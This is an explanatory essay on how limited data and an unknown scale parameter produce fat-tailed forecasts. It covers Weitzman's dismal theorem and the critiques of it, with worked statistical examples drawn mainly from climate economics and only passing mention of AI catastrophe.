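# Limited data, structural uncertainty and fat tails in estimates of AI catastrophe

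## Tails, spread and learning from data

An AI catastrophe is harm that artificial intelligence systems cause on a very large scale, with human extinction as the worst case. Researchers and forecasters estimate the probability of such an event, although nothing of that size has ever happened and they have almost no direct data. A statistical question is whether this lack of data should itself raise the probability they give to the worst outcomes.

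In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that limited data should raise the probability we give to extreme warming. Scientists have to infer from limited experience how strongly the climate amplifies a given rise in greenhouse gases. They learn a good deal about the middle of the range of possible values and little about its far end, because they have not observed extreme warming. A forecaster who averages over every value the evidence leaves open will give extreme warming far more probability than one who treats the value as known. Weitzman estimated about a 5 per cent chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases eventually warms the planet by more than 10°C, and about a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and argued that the fuzzier the probabilities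 of extreme events, the more reason a risk-averse society has to take them into account.

The numbers are the weaker part of the argument. Weitzman averaged the upper percentiles of 22 published studies, then raised the result to allow for gases that warming soils and sea beds might release. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that such averaging is correct only if all the studies rest on exactly the same data. To the extent that they are independent, pooling them should narrow the range. But the theoretical claim does not depend on these figures, and it is the part of the argument that might carry over to other dangers.

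Weitzman listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves), pandemics, "runaway computer systems" and nuclear proliferation as perhaps comparable to climate change in their worst case. He compared such dangers using two quantities from his model: n, the number of observations, and k, the strength of prior knowledge. Large asteroids have a high n, since astronomers know something about orbits and past collisions. In his view, genetically modified crops have a fairly high k, because natural selection has already eliminated nearly all of the countless mutations that have arisen. Climate change has a low n and a low k. He didn't assess runaway computer systems this way. He thought none of the other dangers was nearly as critical as climate change, but offered this as little more than intuition. Nordhaus,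 who doubted much of Weitzman's theory, also listed "robotic enslavement" with asteroids among the exotic possibilities that justify attention to extreme events. Neither economist made a case about AI, and their mentioning it is not evidence that AI risk has the structure the theory needs.

### Learning an unknown scale

A small example shows that structure. Suppose a commuter starts using a new bus route. The bus is on time on average, but on any given morning it may come a few minutes early or late. A probability density is a curve drawn over the possible delays, and the area under it between two delays is the probability that the delay falls between them. Assume the curve is normal, or bell-shaped, and centred on zero delay. Its scale parameter is the number that stretches or shrinks the curve without changing its form. For a normal curve, this is the standard deviation. A quantile is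 the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. With a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the 95th percentile is a delay of 3.3 minutes and the 99th is 4.7 minutes. With a standard deviation of 10 minutes, they are 16.4 and 23.3 minutes.

The commuter does not know the standard deviation. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose she considers only two values, 2 minutes and 10 minutes, and gives each a probability of one half before her first trip. These probabilities are her prior. Over three mornings the bus comes 1 minute early, 2 minutes late and 3 minutes late.

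The likelihood of a candidate is the probability density of the data if that candidate is true. For a normal curve with standard deviation s, it is proportional to s^(−3) × e^(−14/(2s²)), where 14 is the sum of the squared delays. This comes to about 0.0217 for 2 minutes and 0.00093 for 10 minutes, so the likelihood of 2 minutes is roughly 23 times that of 10. She multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives a posterior of 96 per cent for 2 minutes and 4 per cent for 10.

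To forecast tomorrow's delay, she uses the posterior-predictive distribution, which averages the two normal curves with weights of 96 and 4 per cent. If she knew that the standard deviation was 2 minutes, she would expect a bus more than ten minutes late about once in 3.5 million mornings. Under the averaged forecast, she expects one about once in 150. Almost all of that probability comes from the 10-minute standard deviation, which she has nearly ruled out. With that standard deviation, the bus would be more than ten minutes late on 16 per cent of mornings, and 4 per cent of 16 per cent is about 0.65 per cent. Even after she has seen three mornings with no delay above three minutes, a delay of more than ten minutes is still some twenty thousand times more probable than it would be if she were sure of the smaller value.

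Her ignorance of the standard deviation is an example of structural uncertainty. She does not know a parameter of the process that produces the delays, which is distinct from the randomness of each morning's delay. Weitzman loosely describes the mechanism as taking "probability distributions of probability distributions", which spreads out the forecast and moves probability into its tails.

The forecast in the bus example doesn't have a fat tail, because with two candidates its far end has the shape of the wider normal curve, and normal curves don't have fat tails however wide they are. A fat tail would require candidates with no upper limit on their width. Weitzman's standard case includes such candidates, and averaging over them turns the normal curve into a Student-t distribution, which has more probability at its extremes.

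### What makes a tail fat

The tail of a distribution is the region of rare, extreme values. In a fat tail, probability falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman separates fat tails from thin ones using the moment-generating function, which is the expected value of e^(tX) for an uncertain quantity X and a positive number t. To calculate it, the probability of each outcome is multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with the size of the outcome, and the products are added up. The tail is thin if the sum is finite and fat if it is infinite. Weitzman's definition doesn't specify which values of t count, but he classes the gamma distribution as thin-tailed, and its sum is finite only when t is small enough. So a tail is thin if the sum is finite for some positive t, and fat if it is infinite for all of them.

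A normal distribution is thin-tailed because its density falls like e^(−x²/2), which is eventually faster than any exponential decay e^(−kx). Any distribution with a finite upper limit is thin-tailed too, since the probability of exceeding that limit is zero.

The standard fat-tailed case is the Pareto distribution, or power law, in which the probability of exceeding x is x^(−α) for x above 1, where α is the tail exponent. Doubling x halves the probability of exceeding it when α is 1 and divides that probability by eight when α is 3, so a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. The Student-t distribution looks like a normal curve in the middle but has power-law tails, with an exponent equal to a parameter called the degrees of freedom. The lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normal, is harder to classify because its tail falls faster than any power law but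 more slowly than any exponential, though it is fat by Weitzman's criterion.

Other authors define fat tails differently. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) reserve "fat" for tails that eventually behave like a Pareto distribution's and call the lognormal merely heavy-tailed. Nordhaus says that no definition is generally accepted, and cites a three-class scheme in which even the normal distribution counts as medium-tailed.

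| Distribution | How the probability of exceeding x falls | Weitzman | Three-class scheme in Nordhaus | Conte and Kelly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded (e.g. uniform) | zero beyond a limit | thin | thin | not fat |
| Normal | faster than exponentially | thin | medium | thin |
| Lognormal | between exponential and power law | fat | no class fits | heavy, not fat |
| Student-t | as a power law | fat | fat | fat |
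| Pareto | as a power law | fat | fat | fat |

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, conceded "some wiggle room" in these definitions but said that everyone calls exponential or faster decline thin and polynomial or slower decline fat. The three-class scheme departs from that usage, at least in name.

Weitzman chose his definition of a fat tail because of its link to the value of consumption in his model. An extra unit of consumption becomes exponentially more valuable as the logarithm of consumption falls, so its expected value is a moment-generating function, which a fat bad tail makes infinite. Nordhaus calls the definition tautological because it coincides with the condition for Weitzman's "dismal theorem" about unlimited expected losses. That criticism seems fair against anyone who offers fat tails as an independent explanation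 of the infinite value. It does not apply to the claim that an unknown scale produces such tails, because that claim does not follow from the definition and has to be proved.

Whether a tail is fat also depends on the variable being measured. If losses in dollars follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the probability that the logarithm of the loss exceeds y declines exponentially, as e^(−αy), so the same losses are fat-tailed in dollars and thin-tailed in log-dollars. Weitzman's 2009 model concerns the logarithm of consumption, and in his 2011 article he applies the term "fat-tailed" to the logarithm of the welfare loss. A fat tail in a logarithm is a much stronger claim than a fat tail in dollars or deaths, so a claim that a danger is fat-tailed is incomplete unless it names the variable.

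A power law has a finite mean only if its exponent is above 1, and a finite variance only if its exponent is above 2. If the exponent is exactly 1, outcomes between 1 and 10 contribute about 2.3 to the mean. Outcomes between 10 and 100 are a tenth as probable but ten times as large, so they also contribute about 2.3. Every further tenfold band adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. The running average of data from such a distribution never settles down, but drifts until one enormous observation pulls it sharply upwards. *Fat Tails and Tail Dependence*, a short note from Experts in Uncertainty, describes this behaviour as whiplash.

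Records give a rough sign of whether a quantity has a fat tail. Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011) point out in *Fat-Tailed Distributions* that the tallest person alive will not be twice as tall as the second tallest. Hurricane Katrina in 2005, by contrast, cost more than twice as much as the previous record holder, Hurricane Andrew (91 billion dollars against 41.5 billion, in 2011 prices). The physical intensity of hurricanes behaves more like height. Conte and Kelly note that the lowest central pressure on record, in Hurricane Patricia in 2015, beat the old record by 1.1 per cent. The sign is loose, however, since Conte and Kelly put Katrina only 10 per cent above the next most damaging storm since 1980 when damages are normalised to make different years comparable.

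### Tail and spread

Spread is how widely the bulk of a distribution is dispersed, and it does not determine the shape of the tail. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 is far wider than a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1. If both are centred on zero, the probability of a value above 20 is 2.3 per cent under the normal and about 0.014 per cent under the Student-t. But the probability of a value above 50 is about 0.3 in a million under the normal and about 9 in a million under the Student-t, and the ratio between the two grows without limit at higher values. Even if the normal were wider still, the Student-t would have the larger probability beyond some higher value.

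One can also hold spread constant by measuring each distribution in its own standard deviations. Conte and Kelly find that a value more than three standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 0.13 per cent under a normal distribution and 1.5 per cent under a Pareto distribution with exponent 3.

Another simple measure is the ratio of the 99th percentile to the 95th. For curves centred on zero, stretching the distribution multiplies both percentiles by the same number, so the ratio does not depend on scale. For the bus, the ratio is about 1.41 whether the standard deviation is 2 minutes or 10.

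| Distribution | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Ratio | Value exceeded once in a million | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.64 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 4.75 | 0 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.35 | 4.54 | 1.93 | about 103 | 0 |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 20 | 100 | 5 | 1,000,000 | infinite |
| Lognormal, sigma 2.36, median 0.41 | 20 | 100 | 5 | about 31,000 | about 6.7 |

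The ratio of the 99th percentile to the 95th rises from the normal curve to the Student-t to the Pareto, as the tails get heavier, but it is not a reliable measure of tail weight. If sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is near 2.36, a lognormal has the same ratio of 5 as the Pareto. With a suitable median it also has the same 95th and 99th percentiles, so someone who knew only those two values could not tell the distributions apart. Yet the lognormal's mean is finite and the Pareto's is not, and the values that the two distributions exceed once in a million differ by a factor of more than thirty.

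Weitzman constructed a case of this kind for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He took a Pareto and a normal curve for the upper half of the range and fitted both so that the probability of exceeding 3°C was 50 per cent and that of exceeding 4.5°C was 15 per cent. The formulas in his lecture slides, *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011), imply a Pareto tail exponent of about 2.97. The probability of exceeding 6°C is 6 per cent under the Pareto and 2 per cent under the normal curve, a difference of only about a factor of three. For 10°C, the probabilities are 1.4 per cent and 7 in ten million, and for 12°C they are 0.8 per cent and 3 in ten billion. On the same slide Weitzman asks how anyone would know which tail is right. The two fitted points cannot be used to tell, because both curves match them.

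Adding more quantiles would not determine how fat the tail is. If a forecaster states a dozen, the highest being a 99th percentile of 100, the remaining 1 per cent of probability could lie anywhere above 100. It could all lie between 100 and 101, which makes the tail thin, or it could follow a power law with an infinite mean. Both distributions match every stated quantile, and the same construction works for any finite list. Conte and Kelly find this problem in the climate literature. Studies of climate sensitivity typically report the mean and the 90th or 95th percentile, but large values of these can come from a fat tail or from a thin tail with a high variance. Conte and Kelly knew of no study in 2021 that had tested whether its own results had a fat or thin tail.

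Raw data are more useful than a few quantiles because a long record can make some tails implausible, but a definition that concerns behaviour at infinity is hard to check on any finite sample. Cooke and colleagues make this point and propose an "obesity index" as an alternative. The index is the probability that, among four values drawn at random, the sum of the largest and smallest exceeds the sum of the middle two. It captures much of what people mean by a heavy tail, but it ranks a certain Weibull distribution, whose moments are all finite, as more obese than the Pareto distribution with exponent 1, whose mean is infinite. A sensible measure of how extreme the data look can therefore disagree with the mathematical properties of the tail. A claim that a tail is fat needs further support, either from knowledge of the process that generates the outcomes or, as in Weitzman's work, from an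 argument about how people learn the parameters of that process.

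## How an unknown scale produces a fat tail

The commuter in the bus example considered only two possible values for the standard deviation. Weitzman's 2009 model allows every positive value, so the derivation follows the same steps as the commuter's but uses an integral instead of a sum of two terms.

### From the normal curve to the Student-t

Suppose outcomes follow a normal curve with a known mean μ and an unknown standard deviation s. A forecaster has seen n independent outcomes. Before she saw them, she gave each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k), where k stands for the strength of her prior knowledge. (Weitzman treats the mean as known to keep the notation short, and reports essentially identical results when it is unknown too.)

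Let v be the average squared distance of the observed outcomes from the mean. Its square root is the sample scale, the natural estimate of s. The likelihood of a given s is proportional to s^(−n) × e^(−nv/(2s²)). For the bus, n was 3 and nv was 14. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives the posterior, which is proportional to

s^(−(n+k)) × e^(−nv/(2s²)).

Her forecast for the next outcome y averages the normal curves with these posterior weights. The normal density is proportional to (1/s) × e^(−(y−μ)²/(2s²)), so she has to integrate over s the product

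s^(−(n+k+1)) × e^(−A/(2s²)), where A = nv + (y−μ)².

The substitution s = t√A removes A from the exponential. What remains is A^(−(n+k)/2) times an integral over t that does not involve y. Up to a constant, the forecast density is therefore

f(y) = (1 + (y−μ)²/(nv))^(−(n+k)/2).

This is a Student-t distribution.

Far from the mean, the density falls as |y|^(−(n+k)). Integrating a power law raises its power by one, so the probability of exceeding y falls as y^(−(n+k−1)), and the tail exponent is n+k−1. For a Student-t, this is also the number of degrees of freedom. Weitzman gives the correct density but states the degrees of freedom as n+k, which is one too many. The error doesn't affect his argument, but it matters for calculations with a small n.

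*Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) provides an independent check. It models ignorance as layers of error and arrives at a gamma distribution for the precision, 1/s². Averaging normal curves over a gamma distribution with shape α gives a Student-t density with 2α degrees of freedom, in which the bracketed term is raised to the power −(α + 1/2). Setting α + 1/2 equal to (n+k)/2 again gives n+k−1 degrees of freedom.

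With k = 1, the commuter's predictive distribution after three mornings is a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.16 minutes. She expects a bus more than ten minutes late about once in 105 mornings, not very different from once in 150 with two candidates. She expects a bus more than an hour late once in 20,000 mornings, compared with once in 25 billion with two candidates. Nearly all of the probability of an hour's delay comes from standard deviations above 20 minutes, which have less than 0.2 per cent of her posterior probability but which she had ruled out in advance when she considered only two candidates.

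### Why the prior has this form

Weitzman defends the prior s^(−k) by arguing that a decision should not depend on the unit of measurement, such as whether the commuter counts in minutes or hours. Changing the unit multiplies every s by some constant c, so he requires the prior at cs to be proportional to the prior at s for every c. Powers of s meet this requirement because (cs)^(−k) = c^(−k)s^(−k), and no other priors do.

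The prior e^(−s), for example, depends on the unit used for the standard deviation s. If s is in minutes, the density at 2 minutes is about 3,000 times the density at 10 minutes. If s is in hours, the ratio for the same two values is 1.14. Anyone who uses this prior has to justify the choice of unit, which takes some knowledge of how large the delays are likely to be.

The appeal to units determines the form of the prior but not the value of k. With k = 1, the prior gives equal weight to the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 minutes. The statistician Harold Jeffreys introduced this version in 1932 to describe complete ignorance (Vansteenberghe, 2026, *Quantitative methods in finance*). With k = 2, each tenfold range gets a tenth of the weight of the one below it, so the forecaster favours small scales before seeing any data.

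Weitzman calls k a crude measure of the strength of prior knowledge. Raising k by one has exactly the same effect as adding an observation equal to the mean, because each multiplies the posterior by 1/s. A forecaster with k = 3 therefore reaches the same posterior as one with k = 1 who has also seen two outcomes equal to the mean. The choice of k matters a good deal when there are few observations. With three observations and a sample scale of 1, the probability of an outcome more than 5 above the mean is 0.8 per cent if k = 1 and 0.07 per cent if k = 3.

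The weights s^(−k) add up to infinity for every k, so this prior isn't strictly a probability distribution. The posterior is a probability distribution if n+k is greater than 1 and the observations don't all equal the mean. Vansteenberghe notes that such a prior causes no trouble for expected utility if only a finite range of outcomes matters to the decision, because one can then rescale it over that range. That argument doesn't apply to Weitzman's main theorem, which concerns unlimited losses. A forecaster who knows something about absolute sizes can choose a prior that falls faster than any power of s, which removes the power-law tail.

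### Starting from a curve with no tail

The normal curve makes the integral easy, but the result holds without it. Suppose the commuter is sure that the bus is never more than *a* minutes early or late and that every delay within those limits is equally likely, but she doesn't know *a*. If she knew it, she would give delays outside those limits zero probability.

She has seen a delay of 3 minutes, so a is at least 3. For such values, the likelihood of her three observations is proportional to a^(−3), and with a prior of 1/a the posterior is proportional to a^(−4). This is a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 3. Averaging over this distribution gives a probability of (3/y)³/8 that the next bus is more than y minutes late, for any y above 3. Her forecast therefore has a power-law tail, although every candidate distribution she considers has a strict upper limit. She expects a delay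 of more than ten minutes once in about 300 mornings and one of more than an hour once in 64,000.

More generally, each outcome can be written as μ + sZ, where Z has a fixed distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density, φ, can have almost any shape as long as it is positive around zero and its bad tail is thin. The density of an observation y is then (1/s) × φ((y−μ)/s). When s is very large compared with the data, (y−μ)/s is close to zero for every observation, so φ is close to the constant φ(0). Each observation then contributes a factor of about 1/s to the likelihood, up to a constant, so the likelihood of n observations falls as s^(−n). The posterior therefore falls as s^(−(n+k)) whatever the shape of φ.

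The power-law tail of s carries over to the outcome. Z exceeds some positive value with some probability, so suppose it exceeds one half with probability 30 per cent. Whenever s is above 2y and Z is above one half, the outcome is more than y above the mean. The probability of such an outcome is therefore at least 30 per cent of the probability that s exceeds 2y, which falls only as a power of y. *Generalized infinite factorization models* (2021), a statistics paper on an unrelated problem, contains a lemma giving the same result for positive quantities, where the product of two factors has a power-law tail if either factor does.

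This happens because modest observations are weak evidence against a very large scale. Each observation is half as likely under a scale of 2,000 as under a scale of 1,000, since under either scale all the data fall in the flat middle of the curve. Knowing the exact shape of φ doesn't change this.

### How much probability is in the tail

A fat tail can contain very little probability. If k = 1 and the sample scale is 1, the forecast is a standard Student-t distribution with n degrees of freedom.

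| Observations | Probability of exceeding 5 | Compared with a known scale | Probability of exceeding 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.77% (1 in 130) | 27,000 times | 1 in 940 |
| 10 | 0.027% (1 in 3,700) | 940 times | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 30 | 0.0012% (1 in 86,000) | 41 times | 1 in 44 billion |
| 100 | 0.00012% (1 in 820,000) | 4 times | 1 in 2 × 10^16 |
| Scale known to be 1 | 0.00003% (1 in 3.5 million) | 1 | 1 in 1.3 × 10^23 |

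Every forecast from a finite number of observations is fat-tailed. With thirty observations, an outcome above 10 is about three trillion times as probable as it would be if the scale were known. Far enough out, each doubling of the threshold divides the probability by roughly a billion and never by more, whereas under the normal curve the divisor keeps growing. But the probability of an outcome above 10 is still only one in 44 billion, which is too small to matter for most decisions unless the loss is large enough to make up for the odds. Judging whether a fat tail matters therefore requires knowing n and k, at least roughly.

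In the derivation, n counts independent draws from the distribution the forecaster wants to predict. Weitzman has no such draws for climate catastrophe. He admits to pretending that people learn about it by observing past consumption growth, and he suggests that each data point might stand for the findings of one scientific or economic study. Taken literally, that suggestion weakens his case, because he had 22 studies of climate sensitivity, and with n = 22 and k = 1 the probability of exceeding 5 is about 1 in 38,000. The Pareto curve he fitted to climate sensitivity has a tail exponent of about 3, which is what three observations would give.

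The lower number is defensible because studies that draw on the same temperature records and similar models are far from independent. But n then becomes a judgement about how many independent observations the evidence is equivalent to, and the model has no rule for making that judgement. The probability of exceeding 5 differs by a factor of almost 300 between n = 3 and n = 22.

### The dismal theorem

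Weitzman asked what such a forecast implies for a society that dislikes risk. Let C be future consumption, after subtracting all damage from climate change, as a multiple of present consumption. The outcome in his model is Y = ln C. He assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures relative risk aversion, and takes 2 as a plausible value of η. At that value, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much.

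Ignoring time discounting, society would give up an amount of present consumption equal to the expected value of C^(−η) for one certain extra unit in the future. Since C^(−η) equals e^(−ηY), this expected value is again the moment-generating function of Y, evaluated at −η. It equals e^(−ημ + η²s²/2) if Y is normal with a known s, but is infinite if s is unknown and Y has a Student-t distribution.

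Each time Y falls by 1, consumption shrinks by a factor of about 2.7, and with η = 2 the value of an extra unit grows by a factor of about 7.4. With three observations and k = 1, the probability density falls as the fourth power of the distance, so at a distance of 11 it is still 68 per cent of its value at 10. The product of value and probability is therefore about five times as large at 11 as at 10. The product keeps growing beyond that, so its sum over all outcomes is infinite. A larger n delays the point at which the product starts to grow but cannot prevent the growth, because an exponential eventually overtakes any power.

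The dismal theorem generalises this. To avoid working with infinities directly, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption and treats anything worse as if it were at the floor. He derives the floor's height from how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own ruin. He then shows that, for any n and k, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. This holds for any of the distribution shapes described above, and for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number however poor society becomes.

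No society has a floor of exactly zero, so the practical question is how fast the value grows as the floor falls. Suppose the sample scale of Y is 0.1, meaning that consumption typically varies by about a tenth, and that k = 1, η = 2 and μ = 0.

| Floor, as a share of present consumption | Value of a certain future unit, 3 observations | 10 observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| 0.1% | 5.5 | 1.03 |
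| 0.01% | about 170 | 1.03 |

If the scale were known to be 0.1, the value would be 1.02 in every row. With three observations, the value depends almost entirely on the floor, and nobody has good information about the floor. With ten, the floor makes no visible difference, and the value would double only if the floor were below a billionth of present consumption.

With any given floor, enough observations bring the value as close as one likes to what it would be if the scale were known. But no number of observations is enough for every floor, because a low enough floor can still push the value as high as one likes. Mathematicians call this non-uniform convergence. Weitzman says it turns numerical applications of his theorem into "a practical nightmare", because a critic can always ask what would happen if the floor were lower.

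The critic's question matters when n+k is small, but very little when it is moderately large. Weitzman accepts that conventional analysis works once n+k is reasonably large relative to the value society places on avoiding ruin. In his formula with η = 2, the floor is roughly 1 divided by that value, so the last row of the table corresponds to a value of about 10,000, a hundred times the conventional estimate he starts from. Ten independent observations are still enough at that value. A larger sample scale would require more, but the infinite limit alone is no reason to expect trouble with the floors and numbers of observations people face in practice.

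### Earlier versions of the argument

The key result about power-law tails predates its application to climate. Weitzman credits it to 1999 work by the economist Michael Schwarz, who required that a rational agent's beliefs and actions not depend on the unit of measurement. In passages that Vansteenberghe quotes, Schwarz argued that even an agent with relevant data will hold beliefs about the tail that are close to Jeffreys' ignorance prior, because the data contain little information about the tail.

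Schwarz held that an agent with such beliefs ends up with a distribution that has no finite moments, not even a finite mean. The derivation above does not support a conclusion that strong. With k = 1, three observations give the Student-t forecast a tail exponent of 3, so its mean and variance are both finite. Someone who relies only on Weitzman's model therefore can't use it to support Schwarz's claim.

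Schwarz also stressed that his theory describes an agent's beliefs about the tail, not the frequency of extreme events, so statistics on outliers can neither support nor refute it. The bus's delays, for example, may well follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, so that a delay of an hour will never happen. The commuter's forecast still has a fat tail because she doesn't know this. A fat tail derived in this way reflects how little the forecaster knows, and it gives her no reason to think that the process itself produces extreme outcomes.

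John Geweke worked out the example of the normal curve and the Student-t in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001). CRRA stands for constant relative risk aversion, which means that the utility function's η is fixed. Geweke showed that with this function, small changes in the assumed distribution or in prior information can decide whether expected utility exists at all. He treated this as a limitation of a popular utility function. One can accept his mathematics and conclude that economists should use a different function.

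In a draft on the stock market, *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"*, Weitzman (2005) drew another lesson, arguing that the sensitivity was a clue to how investors behave. He reports that he had derived similar results independently before two readers pointed him to Geweke's note. American shares had returned about 6 percentage points a year more than safe assets, while the standard formula, with η = 2 and the variance of past consumption growth, implied a gap of 0.08 points. That formula treats the variance as known. If investors are unsure of it, they fear a collapse in consumption that the past data do not contain, and they demand a much higher return on shares.

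A single number in the model controls how uncertain investors are. Weitzman found that one value of it almost exactly reproduced the return on shares, the low return on safe assets and the volatility of the stock market. This is some evidence that people act on fat-tailed beliefs, but it is limited because Weitzman worked backwards from market prices to find the beliefs that would explain them, and changing the same number can make the predicted gap between the two returns as large as one likes.

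*Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles* (Weitzman 2007), the published version, describes the thickening of the tail as permanent. In the model derived here, that is true of the tail's shape, but its weight shrinks quickly as observations accumulate. The 2007 article also lets the structure of the economy change over time, so old observations lose some of their relevance and a long record may be only as informative as a few current ones. Weitzman thought this version was also more relevant to climate change, but used the simpler one in 2009 because the extra complexity did not seem justified in an applied paper.

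## How far the tail depends on the prior

The commuter in the bus example considered every positive standard deviation. Suppose she learns that the company sends a replacement for any bus that falls far behind, and concludes that the standard deviation can't exceed 20 minutes. After three mornings, she had already assigned less than 0.2 per cent posterior probability to values above that, so her forecast of a bus more than ten minutes late hardly changes, from once in 105 mornings to once in 112. But she now expects a bus more than an hour late once in 1.3 million mornings instead of once in 20,000.

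The main objection to Weitzman's argument is that the prior determines the tail where there are no data. At large scales s, the likelihood falls only as s^(−n), so any decline faster than a power law has to come from the prior, and Weitzman's prior, s^(−k), is itself a power law.

Weitzman writes in a footnote to his 2009 article that a guaranteed future unit of consumption has infinite value unless the prior falls faster than any power of s. With such a prior, he concedes, the value is finite but depends critically on the knowledge the forecaster has built into the prior.

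The footnote's condition is too weak to make the value finite. The prior e^(−s) falls faster than any power, but if outcomes are normal for a given s, the forecast's tail falls only about as fast as e^(−1.5y^(2/3)). That is slower than exponential, so the tail is still fat and the value is still infinite. A prior that excludes every scale above some ceiling makes the value finite. The table uses the earlier case of three observations with a sample scale of 0.1, k = 1 and η = 2, but with a ceiling on the scale instead of a floor under consumption.

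| Largest scale the prior allows | Posterior probability this removes | Value of a certain future unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.14% | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.017% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.005% | about 330 |
| 4 | 0.002% | about 87 million |
| No limit | none | infinite |

Weitzman's reply is right here. If two forecasters disagree only about possibilities that both consider less likely than one in 5,000, one can arrive at 1.2 and the other at 87 million. But the reply also applies to his own prior, which gives an infinite value because it allows scales of any size. The data don't support that choice any more than they support a ceiling of 2. A scale of 3 means that consumption typically rises or falls by a factor of about 20. Someone with good reason to rule out such a world gets an answer close to 1.02, the value for a known scale.

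### Which premises the critics reject

Nordhaus doubts that scientists learn the way the model describes. Most of what they know about climate sensitivity comes from applying physical principles, and until recently none of their judgements about it came from sampling historical data. He sees little reason to model this process as a forecaster who starts with no information and collects independent draws.

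Nordhaus also thinks the evidence supports an upper limit on climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica record carbon dioxide and temperature over 400,000 years. A regression of temperature on the logarithm of carbon dioxide gives about 13°C of warming per doubling, or 10.8°C after an adjustment for the stronger warming near the poles. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the regression overstates the gas's effect on temperature, so Nordhaus treats the result as an upper bound and suggests cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. He cites *Bounded Uncertainty and Climate Change Economics*, in which Christopher Costello and colleagues (2010) analysed the effect of a finite upper limit on the uncertain parameter. In Nordhaus's account, such a limit rules out the dismal theorem.

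The bound depends on extrapolating from a record of ice ages, which may be a poor guide to a planet several degrees warmer than today's. Weitzman had also answered in 2009 that a limit on warming doesn't limit the loss, because nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do. At 12°C, the damage function in Nordhaus's own economic model puts the loss at 26 per cent of output. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is then worth 1.8 times what it is worth today. If warming of T degrees instead divides consumption by 1 + T, the same 12°C makes an extra unit worth 169 times as much as today. The ceiling removes the infinity, but the value of an extra unit at 12°C still differs by a factor of more than 90 between the two damage functions.

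The second of these damage functions comes from Pindyck (2010), *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. Pindyck rejects a different premise, Weitzman's assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. He accepts that its value should become very large, perhaps a multiple of what people will pay to avoid a death, but not infinite. Nordhaus illustrates the problem with an asteroid that would cost 10 trillion dollars to deflect. If the penalty for zero consumption were unlimited, society would pay this however small the chance of impact, even at one in 10^1,000,000.

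If the value of an extra unit has a maximum, a fat tail no longer guarantees a higher expected loss. Pindyck compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution of warming with a fat-tailed Pareto-type distribution whose tail exponent is 4/3. Both give warming about a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5°C, but the chance of exceeding 10°C is 0.7 per cent under the exponential and 4.1 per cent under the Pareto. With η = 2 and no maximum, the expected value of an extra unit is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto. If the value stops rising at 5°C of warming, his formulas give 10.4 for the exponential and 7.9 for the Pareto. The Pareto gives the higher value once the maximum is moved up to nearly 10°C, and with a maximum at 15°C the values are 13 for the exponential and 17 for the Pareto.

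The thin tail justifies more spending in the first case because of the middle of the distribution. Pindyck's two curves agree at only one point, and the exponential gives a 36 per cent chance of more than 2°C of warming, while the Pareto gives 23 per cent. His example therefore supports the claim that tail shape alone doesn't determine how much to spend on prevention. The probability of extreme warming still matters, and he says that anyone concerned only with extreme outcomes should respond more strongly to the fat tail.

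Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history. He collected changes in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and fitted a power law to the declines. The tail exponent was 4.2 for declines above about 15 per cent and 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, for those above 70 per cent. Taking 3 as a representative figure, he concluded that the value of an extra unit would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he thought higher than people's observed aversion to risk.

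Nordhaus's threshold is one too high. If the probability that consumption falls below a fraction c of its former level is proportional to c³, its density is proportional to c², and the integral of c² × c^(−η) near zero is infinite once η reaches 3. Pindyck puts the usual estimates of η between 1.5 and 4. With the exponent for the worst declines, the threshold is only 2.4, so the historical record is less reassuring than Nordhaus claims. The record is also weak evidence either way, because his ten-year periods overlap and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. As Schwarz pointed out, such records also can't refute a tail that describes a forecaster's beliefs.

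### What Weitzman gave up

In his 2011 reply, Weitzman called infinity "a side show". He argued that truncating a distribution or capping a utility function easily removes the infinite value, but leaves a large number that depends on obscure details of how the analyst did it. In his deliberately rough example, Americans' choices about risk imply that they value avoiding one death at about 10 million dollars, or 200 years of average income. If there is a 1 in 20 chance of warming that kills everyone, each person should therefore give up about ten years' income to prevent it. That figure should be lower because the catastrophe would be centuries away, and higher because it would also mean the loss of all future people, but nobody can calculate by how much.

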